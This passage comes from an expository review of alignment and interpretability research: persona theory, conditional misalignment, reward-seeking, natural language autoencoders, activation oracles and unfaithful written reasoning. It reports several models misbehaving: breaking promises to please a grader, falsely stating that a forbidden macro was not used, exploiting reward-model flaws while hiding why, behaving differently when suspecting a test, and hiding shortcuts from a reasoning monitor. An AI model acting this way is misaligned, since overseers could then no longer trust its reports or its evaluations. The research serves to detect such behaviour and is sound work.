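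Researchers could get the missing numbers from the base model. Before any fine-tuning, they could show it the training examples, have it continue with a description of the person who wrote them, and publish a prediction of how the fine-tuned model will behave. A series of correct predictions for unfamiliar datasets would be much better evidence than another explanation of a known result.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when someone said they were bored on a fishing trip, rather than a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. This fits the claim that context selects among several versions of the Assistant, since the training data showed someone who gave dangerous recipes only for fish.

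Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had a similar effect. When 20% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string. Further training on good examples also hid the problem instead of removing it. Wang and colleagues had found that 200 good examples fully suppressed misalignment on their tests, but Dubiński and colleagues could still bring it out with code-related prompts after training on 10,000 good examples.

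Two of their results are harder to reconcile with the theory. In one, they used GPT-4.1 to repeat the experiment in which users ask for insecure code for educational purposes. The model became misaligned when the test questions also mentioned an educational purpose. If the stated purpose had removed the evidence of malice, the prompt should have had no malicious character to bring back. Perhaps the network treated the requests as malicious despite the stated purpose, but that would need separate evidence.

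In the other result, researchers added instructions during training to make bad behaviour seem acceptable, and later prompts of a similar form could trigger misalignment even when they meant the opposite. If the model were playing a character, we would expect the meaning of an instruction to matter most. These models seem to have learned, at least partly, to associate bad behaviour with the surface form of a prompt. Marks and colleagues could reply that context selects the persona, whether through meaning or form, but then the theory would be little help in predicting which contexts are dangerous.

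### Are there aims outside the character?

Even if the Assistant is a character, the network might also have aims of its own. Marks and colleagues call this the question of exhaustiveness, meaning whether someone who fully understood the Assistant would ever be surprised by the AI system.

They describe a range of possible answers. At one extreme, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off to pursue its own goals. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. In between, it might have a simple "router" that chooses between characters in a way that serves some aim none of them has.

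Their example of a router is a network that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be well informed but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives the user although neither character is lying, so a probe trained to detect lying characters might miss the deception.

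When post-trained models write outside a chat, they show few signs of a hidden agent. Given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual dialogue format, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the sentence as part of a computer file and continued the file, as a base model might. If the network were hiding its own aims behind the Assistant character, one might expect some sign of them here.

Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message that broke off just before the result of a coin flip. The message said that heads would mean a probability problem of a kind the model prefers, and tails would mean helping to poison a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variations, it favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task, while its base model usually gave each side about 50%.

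The Assistant was not speaking at that point, so a network that only simulated a fair coin should have given both outcomes equal probability. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, that it may have learned to write stories in which things go the Assistant's way, or that the Assistant's traits may have carried over into the network's other writing. The experiment rules out a network that applies the Assistant's preferences only when writing the Assistant's lines, but it doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

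More reinforcement learning could make the question more pressing. Networks that learned chess and Go without any human games became very good at pursuing a goal with no personas to draw on. Marks and colleagues say the theory didn't seem to become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they describe this as an intuition.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured one change that reinforcement learning can cause. A model is reward-seeking, in their sense, to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is the process that scores its output. While the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave alike. Højmark and colleagues separated them by changing the models' beliefs:

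1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, which said that the grader prefers one option and another authority prefers the opposite. In the simplest version, the options were harmless coding styles, such as single or double quotation marks.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described what people and graders wanted, not how AI models behave.
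3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each one chose the first option.

If R₁ is the rate when the grader prefers that option and R₂ is the rate when the other authority does, the measure is

Δ = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known authority. The method usually identified the right authority, but did less well for the model trained to please users.

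They then applied it to four stages of an OpenAI o3 reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. How it resolved conflicts between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less, which is evidence that the model was not just becoming more responsive to authority in general.

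In a more serious test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed the tool to finish its task. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Stage of training | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
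| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The result comes from a single training run, and the documents may have changed other things about the model besides the intended beliefs. The increase was small or uncertain on some of the coding tasks. But training that rewards cheating had a similar effect on another model. On one coding-style test, the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version that had learned to cheat on coding tests shifted by 86 points.

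This doesn't show that the aims lie outside the character. A character can want high marks, as a student who studies only for the exam does. In one transcript, the late o3 model reasoned that "we are ChatGPT" and wanted to complete the task, then made the promise and broke it. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers aims both inside and outside the character, since it requires only that the model represents the grader and acts on its beliefs about the grader.

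The experiment shows how easily someone could misjudge the character. An observer who saw the late model only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty would have seen it keep 91% of its promises, and might have called it honest. But calling it honest implies that it would keep its promises even without a reward. Descriptions of a persona therefore need testing by intervention, just as descriptions of a circuit do.

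Such tests could also help show whether the model has aims outside the character. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation of graders, and that steering against it changes the model's behaviour and lowers its reward in training. Researchers could look for the same representation in the base model. If it were already active when the base model read about students trying to please an examiner, and steering the finished model with the base model's version also made it seek reward, the persona theory would explain reward-seeking well. If the representation appeared only during reinforcement learning and had no counterpart among the characters in the training text, the case for aims outside the character would be much stronger.

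## Can a model's internal states be put into words?

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had to complete a training task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its script saying that it had not. Nothing it wrote mentioned a grader. Anthropic had trained a second model to describe activations in English, however, and that model's descriptions of Mythos Preview's activations referred to a presumed grader and to the added line as a way of misleading it.

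A trained translator like this one can describe a model's internal states in plain language. The model can also describe them itself, by answering questions about its thinking or writing out its reasoning as it works. These descriptions are the closest anyone has come to the thought log that Chalmers proposed. They are easier to read than the word lists of the Jacobian lens, but they can be false even when they are fluent.

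### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built their translator from two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes an activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor reads only that description and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the activation, z the description and AR(z) the rebuilt version, the loss is the average squared distance between the two:

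L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

A sparse autoencoder has the same aim, but it has to pass the activation through a short list of features, while a natural language autoencoder (NLA) has to pass it through a few hundred words of text. Training repeats four steps:

1. Record activations at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, while the model reads ordinary text.
2. Insert each activation into the verbalizer's prompt, in place of a word's embedding, and have the verbalizer write a description.
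3. Have the reconstructor turn the description back into a vector, and measure the error.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors.

At first the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never received an activation from a middle layer as input. To give both copies a better starting point, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarise what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse.

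They report quality as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The warm start typically gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. Because the measure uses squared distances, a score of 0.7 still leaves a typical error about 55% as long as the activation's distance from the average.

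The loss doesn't require the description to be readable. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. Later versions also had a penalty for straying from their initial writing style. To check for a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the words' ordinary meanings.

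### What the translations helped researchers find

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as if the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples with prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language.

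In another case, the model had to use a code tool for a simple sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer while reading the question, and an attribution graph confirmed this.

They also tested whether editing a description could change what the model did. An earlier Claude model had planned its rhyme when completing a couplet about a carrot, and the NLA's description of Opus 4.6's activation at the same line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activation. The edit worked about half the time, giving lines such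 as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Some failures were odd, including "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Steering towards "mouse" might make a model write the word without any plan, but a second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited only the part of the description about the reward, so that even numbers brought a penalty. When they steered the model with the difference between the original and edited descriptions, it gave odd numbers more often. The behaviour depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

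In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that this experiment found a state that affects the model's choice. They point out that the state might be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions, or a leaning towards one kind of answer, and that all three would respond to the edit in the same way.

### Does the model think it is being tested?

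The same difficulty affects the most important use of NLAs so far, detecting when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. If a model behaves well only because it has recognised a safety test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. In a simulation, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer and declined. It expressed no suspicion in its reasoning in one transcript, but a description of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

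To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random points in each response and counted the response as aware of being tested if any description referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports awareness by this measure in 16% of responses to a test of destructive actions while coding, though the model never mentioned a test there. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% for real conversations.

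Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers changed things that should affect that belief. Steering the model towards a representation of being tested raised the measure, and steering it away lowered it. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged, though several differences were small enough to be due to chance.

These results show that the descriptions track some difference between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld object that the difference could be the artificial style of a prompt or the format of a benchmark. Some of the text counted as awareness supports their objection. For example, "Consistent with swebench task format" shows recognition of a format, not necessarily a belief about being watched. The steering result is harder to explain by format alone, because the researchers made the vector from a prompt telling the model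 that it was being tested. But adding the topic of testing to an activation might make a translator mention tests regardless of what the model believed.

The measure can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. On the blackmail test, it was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, apparently because 50 points cover only a small part of a long response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects a test.

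### Finding a hidden motive

A test with a known answer gives clearer evidence. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on fictional research about 52 flaws in reward models, which are the systems that score a model's answers during training. It then trained the model to exploit most of these flaws, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide why. An AI agent investigated the model and succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting these flaws. With an NLA and no access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

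The NLA's training data did not include the fictional research, so the NLA did not learn about the flaws from that data. But the researchers had made the NLA from copies of the misaligned model, which had been trained on the research. The verbalizer might therefore have drawn part of its answer from what it had already learned rather than from the activations. This does not matter to an auditor who only wants to uncover the secret, but it weakens the evidence that the activations contained the secret.

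The results also depended on which layer's activations the researchers read. They chose a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found features for flaws in reward models. Explanations from NLAs at a later layer often mentioned the model's individual habits but not the reward-model idea that connected them. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to read.

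### Why accurate reconstruction does not make the text true

NLA descriptions contain many false claims. One description of the carrot couplet quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that was not in the prompt. For the Opus 4.6 translator, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, but only 24% of claims about specific details were. The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training, even as reconstruction improved.

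Šekrst and Geld explain how a false description can score well. Suppose the text is described as containing words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model as deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to identify the activation. If it is, the reconstructor will reproduce the activation equally well whether the second part is true, false or missing. Because training rewards a description for identifying a state, it can reward one that is wrong about what the state does.

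Chalnev independently developed a similar translator. Its descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Chalnev took this as confirmation that the training cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim from a description usually increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim related to the text also increased the error more than deleting an unrelated one, so how closely a claim relates to the text may account for much of the effect. The differences were too noisy to identify which individual claims were true. They also concerned only claims about the text, because nobody has known answers against which to check claims about the model's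 thinking. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) likewise describes reconstruction that depends on the wording of a false claim.

A later experiment tested how much the result depends on the warm start. Researchers trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed the summaries that Claude supplied. In one version, every summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Training removed that sentence within 100 steps, presumably because it took up space and was the same for every activation.

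In another version, Claude wrote deliberately false summaries for the warm start. The resulting NLA explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for an NLA with an ordinary warm start. But only 0.7% of its claims were plausible descriptions of the text, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary NLA. Training had lowered the ordinary NLA's figure from 21% to 7.6%.

False text could carry this much information in at least two ways. First, the summaries nearly always quoted the last word correctly, even when everything else was wrong. An NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph, which describes that word, explained 67% of the variance. Second, the false claims may have varied with the text in regular ways. If a verbalizer tends to mention a book when a passage is about exercise, the reconstructor can learn that "book" means exercise.

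The experiment shows that a good reconstruction score can't rule out that most of what Anthropic's NLA writes about Claude is false. It doesn't show that most of it is false, because the model was small and even its ordinary NLA was far less accurate than Anthropic's.

Descriptions can become less useful while reconstruction improves. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested NLAs throughout training on Qwen3-8B. Every measure of usefulness improved in the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing the methods the model used for mathematics problems and when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer may have dropped this information in favour of details that helped the reconstructor more.

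They also tried rewarding claims that another model could verify and penalising false ones. Doing so for the last 50 steps made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, but doing so throughout training made the descriptions vague and hedged. The method can reward only claims about the text, so it may not make claims about the model's reasoning more accurate.

### Asking questions about an activation

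Researchers can ask an activation oracle a specific question, such as "Is this statement true?", about activations they insert into its prompt, whereas they don't specify what an NLA should describe. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained activation oracles on about a million examples. These consisted of questions about the instructions a model was following, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that required predicting the words just before or after the activations.

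They tested the oracles on models trained to conceal information, including one set that gave hints about a word, as in the party game Taboo, but had learned never to say it. When asked directly for the word, the oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, later recovered the word from most such models by subtracting the original model's activations from the trained model's and having an NLA describe the difference.

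Questions make it easier to investigate a particular suspicion, but they can also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question shifted scores by up to 10%. When asked about a model's response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. An unprompted description that mentions Russian is therefore better evidence than a "yes" to "Does the model think the user is Russian?"

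### Is the translator reading the activation or the text?

An activation contains a good deal of information about the text that produced it. A verbalizer, a model that translates activations into words, could therefore recover the text and answer from its own knowledge, and researchers would learn nothing about the model they were studying. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found that some popular tests of factual recall, such as naming a country's currency, could not rule this out. A copy of Llama 3.1 given only the text averaged 64% on these tests, the same as a trained verbalizer given the activations.

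They then taught a target model facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods, and had a verbalizer that hadn't learned these facts answer questions about them from the target's activations. It got every question wrong. When they taught the facts to the verbalizer instead, it answered 12% to 45% of the questions correctly, depending on the attribute, even though the target whose activations it read had never learned them. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so some correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but the higher scores suggest that the verbalizer recognised the names and answered from memory.

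The failure may be partly due to the training. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles, which had more varied training, did recover biographical facts that researchers had taught only to the target. Yet the blog post *current activation oracles are hard to use* reports another failure when the text gave no clue to the answer. The researchers gave Qwen3-32B word problems, some of which lacked a necessary number, and found phrases such as "That means we only need to" that appeared in its reasoning about both the complete and incomplete problems. The oracle gave the same classification for both versions in 53 of 54 cases.

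The oracle did better on a test with steering. When the researchers pushed the model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it showed in the text. It seems able to read some states directly, though perhaps only unusual ones. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that better training data modestly reduced vagueness and invention.

Bazzani and Mossing provide the best evidence against the idea that translators only repeat the input. They asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age, a book's period, and the native language of someone writing in English. They gave it either the text or an NLA's descriptions of the model's activations on that text. It did better with the descriptions for nearly all of the 32 phrasings of each question. The activations apparently contained conclusions that the model did not express when it answered from the text.

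The verbalizer had extra training in describing texts, so it may have recovered the passage and drawn better conclusions from it than Qwen normally does. Claude Opus 4.8 also did much better with the text alone than Qwen did with the descriptions, so an investigator with access to a stronger model would have learned more by showing it the original text.

### Do the descriptions help predict behaviour?

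A good explanation of why a model did something should help someone predict what it would do if the circumstances changed. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tested this on naturally occurring behaviour. In one example, a script contained a function randomNum with parameters named "max" and "min". Gemma-3-27B said in 26 of 30 attempts that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returns 2 to 11. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30, so the original names had misled the model.

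They built a prediction test from thousands of investigations like this. Claude Opus 4.8 received a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and estimated the probability that the change would substantially affect how often the behaviour occurred. In some conditions it could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three improved its predictions. The result was the same when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions, and after attempts to find better ways of using the tools.

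The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not that one caused the other. The NLA's output stated a causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where the change affected behaviour. For example, a description might mention parameter names and a range of numbers without explaining how they were connected.

Researchers often defend NLAs as a source of ideas for other methods to check. Karvonen and colleagues also tested this. They gave two older Claude models descriptions of four behaviours from the NLA paper, including the Russian replies and the rigged tool, and asked for possible causes. At least 60% of the time, the models' first three guesses included the cause the NLA had helped to find. An NLA may therefore add little to a list of sensible guesses about a behaviour already noticed. It is likely to be more useful for finding something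 nobody has noticed, such as a secret that appears in the activations but nowhere in the text.

The experiment excluded interventions on the model because they would have come close to running the test whose result the predictor was trying to predict. It therefore doesn't test the combination that worked for "rabbit" and "mouse", in which researchers use a description to choose a change to the activations and then make that change.

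### Can a model explain itself?

Asking the model is easier than training a translator, but the model's answer may have little to do with how it reached its result. Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the Dallas circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also examined how the model adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the approximate size of the sum. Another, in parallel, determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Only 95 fits both an estimate in the low to middle nineties and a last digit of 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described adding the ones, carrying the one, and adding the tens.

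That is a good description of how people learn to add at school, and the model had presumably learned it from human explanations. It learned to add by predicting the answers to sums in training, which it could do without using the textbook method. Its abilities to add and to explain addition developed separately, and nothing in training required the explanation to match the method it used.

Models may still have some access to their internal states. Lindsey (2025) tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, using an earlier version of the experiment in which a model has to report an injected concept. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before the concept had influenced any text it could read back. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. It almost never reported an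 injected concept when Lindsey had injected nothing, so the successes were not just guesses.

In a second experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also added the concept of bread to its earlier activations, it more often accepted the word as intended, so its answer depended partly on its earlier internal state. But it sometimes made up a reason for using the word. Šekrst and Geld describe a similar effect in people. In one experiment, people chose between photographs of faces, and psychologists secretly swapped the chosen photograph for a rejected one. Many participants then explained why they had preferred the face they were now holding.

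Detecting a concept is easier than identifying what caused a decision. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. This kind of training greatly improved the predictions and brought the trained models about level with Opus 4.8. But when each model was trained on data about the other, it predicted the other's behaviour equally well. If a model could use its own internal states to make these predictions, it should have had an advantage in predicting its own behaviour. These were small models, and the result might be different for larger ones.

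### What written reasoning leaves out

Written reasoning is more plausible as an account of the computation, because the model writes it before answering and each word becomes input for the next. The model can still omit things that affected the answer. A common test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model chooses B with the hint and another option without it, the hint changed the answer, so the reasoning should mention it.

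Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that models usually did not mention hints that had changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and the exact rates may not apply to current ones. In 2026, Karvonen and colleagues also found naturally occurring examples in which a reasoning model's text did not reveal what had caused its behaviour.

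Training can make the omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have greatly underestimated the problem. Google cites the result to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes while reasoning.

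The penalty applied to the text, so the model could avoid it by either taking fewer shortcuts or writing about them less. NLAs have a related problem, because a verbalizer can earn its reward with any text that helps the reconstructor. In both cases, training can make the account look better without making it more accurate.

### When does an account count as evidence?

A single description can contain several kinds of claim, and each kind needs a different check.

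| Claim | How to check it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What the text contains | Read the text | The couplet did not mention a white jacket |
| What information the activation carries | Compare with features or probes, and with descriptions at nearby tokens | An attribution graph also found that the model had computed 491 in advance |
| What that information does | Change it and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted | Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" changed the rhyme about half the time |
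| What the model believes or wants | Separate the belief from other states that could have the same effects | Nobody has yet separated suspicion of a test from recognition of its format |

Agreement between methods is most informative when they are likely to make different mistakes. An NLA and an activation oracle built from the same model share its knowledge, so they may produce the same plausible but false explanation. An attribution graph can also be wrong, but not by making up an explanation in this way. Repetition is weaker evidence but still useful, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims appearing at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

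Šekrst and Geld propose a way to check claims about what a state does. Researchers change one clause in the state's description and see whether the reconstructed activation changes. If it does not, the reconstruction score does not support that clause, and they should mark it as unverified. If it does, they can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether the model behaves as the new wording predicts. Šekrst and Geld also suggest publishing the error rate for claims that researchers can check, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims they cannot.

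Their main worry is that such tests are hardest to carry out where people most want to use NLAs. Researchers can verify that a model planned a rhyme, but when a model has a secret aim, they have no known answer to check against. Karvonen and colleagues therefore measure the tools on similar questions that do have known answers. A tool that can't explain why Gemma misread a function deserves less trust when it describes a hidden motive, although explaining the misreading correctly would not guarantee that it could identify the motive.

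To check whether an NLA is detecting a model's suspicion of being tested or only the format of a test, researchers could give the model benchmark-style problems with convincing evidence that a real customer needs the answers, and ordinary-looking requests with evidence that they come from a test. If the NLA's descriptions mentioned a test whenever the format looked familiar, it would be detecting formats. If they matched the evidence instead, researchers could edit "this is a test" to "this is real", steer the model with the difference, and predict that it would act as it does when it has good reason to think a request is genuine. If that prediction held for kinds of test not used to develop the method, researchers would have good reason to call the state a belief about being tested.

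## Can incompatible explanations pass the same tests?

Suspicion of being tested and recognition of a benchmark's format are hard to tell apart because both could produce the same descriptions and respond to the same edit. Repeating the experiment would make the result more precise, but both explanations would still predict it.

Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind being collected would determine its value. If someone reports only that two numbers add up to 10, repeating the report will not show whether they are 3 and 7 or 4 and 6. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues) distinguishes this from estimation error, which shrinks as data accumulates. To fix a failure of identifiability, a researcher needs a different kind of observation or an extra assumption.

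One example is a network with two parallel pathways, each sufficient for some behaviour. A circuit that contains only one pathway reproduces the behaviour, whichever pathway it is. Removing single components from the full network shows that the right explanation has to include both. If only one pathway were responsible, the behaviour would disappear when that pathway was removed, but it continues because the other pathway still produces it.

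### Three readings of one small network

Suppose a network should output "true" when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. Logicians call this function XOR. The network has two hidden units, X and Y:

X = A + B

Y = max(0, A + B − 0.5)

output = 3X − 4Y, where anything above 0.5 counts as "true"

| Inputs A, B | X | Y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (false) |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 (true) |
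| 1, 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 (false) |

Here are three ways to interpret it.

| Reading | What X stands for | What Y stands for | How the network gets its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | "At least one" (true above 0.5) | "Both" (true above 1) | At least one, and not both |
| Negated | "Neither" (true below 0.5) | "Both" (true above 1) | Not (neither or both) |
| Reversed | "Both" (true above 1.5) | "At least one" (true above 0.25) | At least one, and not both |

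All three fit every row of the first table. There are only four possible inputs, so no other input could distinguish them.

The plain and negated readings use different formulas, but "neither" is the opposite of "at least one". They will also give the same predictions for any swap of activations, so they differ only in notation.

The reversed reading conflicts with the plain one. When the inputs are 0 and 1, X stands for a true statement on the plain reading and a false one on the reversed reading. An interchange intervention can decide between them by running the network on (0, 1) while giving X the value it has on (0, 0). "Both" is false for each of those inputs, so on the reversed reading the output should stay "true". On the plain reading, "at least one" has become false, so the output should be "false". The network computes 3 × 0 − 4 × 0.5 = −2, which is "false". Its output also matches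 the plain reading for every other swap of X or Y.

### Counting every explanation

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such alternatives in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed XOR perfectly. They searched in two directions, matching the two ways researchers usually work.

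In one search, the researchers listed every possible circuit, ran each one on its own, and kept those that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, so that each neuron's label followed from the labels of the neurons feeding into it. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 consistent labellings each, or more than 45,000 explanations in total.

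In the other search, they began with a formula and looked for groups of neurons that could hold its intermediate steps. A match counted only if its interchange intervention accuracy was 1. They tried just two formulas and found 159 matches, including some for each.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that began with formulas. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

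These totals exaggerate the disagreement. Adding one idle connection to a circuit makes it count as a new one, and each neuron with two possible labels can double the number of labellings. Some of the alternatives also differ only in notation. In another XOR network, the plain and negated formulas both matched the same two neurons. But some conflicts were real. In one circuit from that network, the same neuron could mean "not both" or "neither", depending on the cutoff between its high and low values, much as in the reversed reading above.

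The search that began with circuits never swapped activations, so it could not rule out such readings. The search that began with formulas swapped them, but its score covers only one variable at a time. Swapping several variables together might eliminate some of the 159 matches. Méloux and colleagues also note that the full definition of causal abstraction is stricter than this score, because it also requires an account of the parts an explanation leaves out.

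### Which disagreements matter?

We can explain a cash register by the addition it performs, by how it carries digits, or by its gears, and all three explanations can be true. Méloux and colleagues therefore call two explanations incompatible only if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different computations or place the same computation in different parts of the network.

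| How the explanations differ | Example | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Level | The register adds; the register carries digits | No |
| Notation | "At least one, and not both"; "not (neither or both)" | No |
| Parts included | One of two parallel pathways; the other | Only if someone says that one pathway does all the work |
| Role of the same part | X means "at least one"; X means "both" | Yes |

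Circuits found in language models often include different parts, but these differences don't always mean that the models use different mechanisms. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used an automatic method to find circuits for a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D and must later continue A B C with D. They varied how common the tokens were and ran each search three times in five models from Pythia, an open family of language models, which produced 75 circuits. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and in all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers that the researchers had trained to use two separate rules.

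However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits produced by different but defensible analysis choices and found that they were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore need to test whether two circuits do the same job instead of judging by how much they overlap.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of groups of 12 neurons in three small language models. Each model answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. Copying the 12 neurons' activations from a question about the hero made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Copying caused this kind of change for 28 of 32 questions. For 17 of those 28, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to cause it. Someone who had found only one of these subsets might have taken it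 for the only mechanism. Such pairs were more common when the model was less confident, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for confidence after seeing some of the results.

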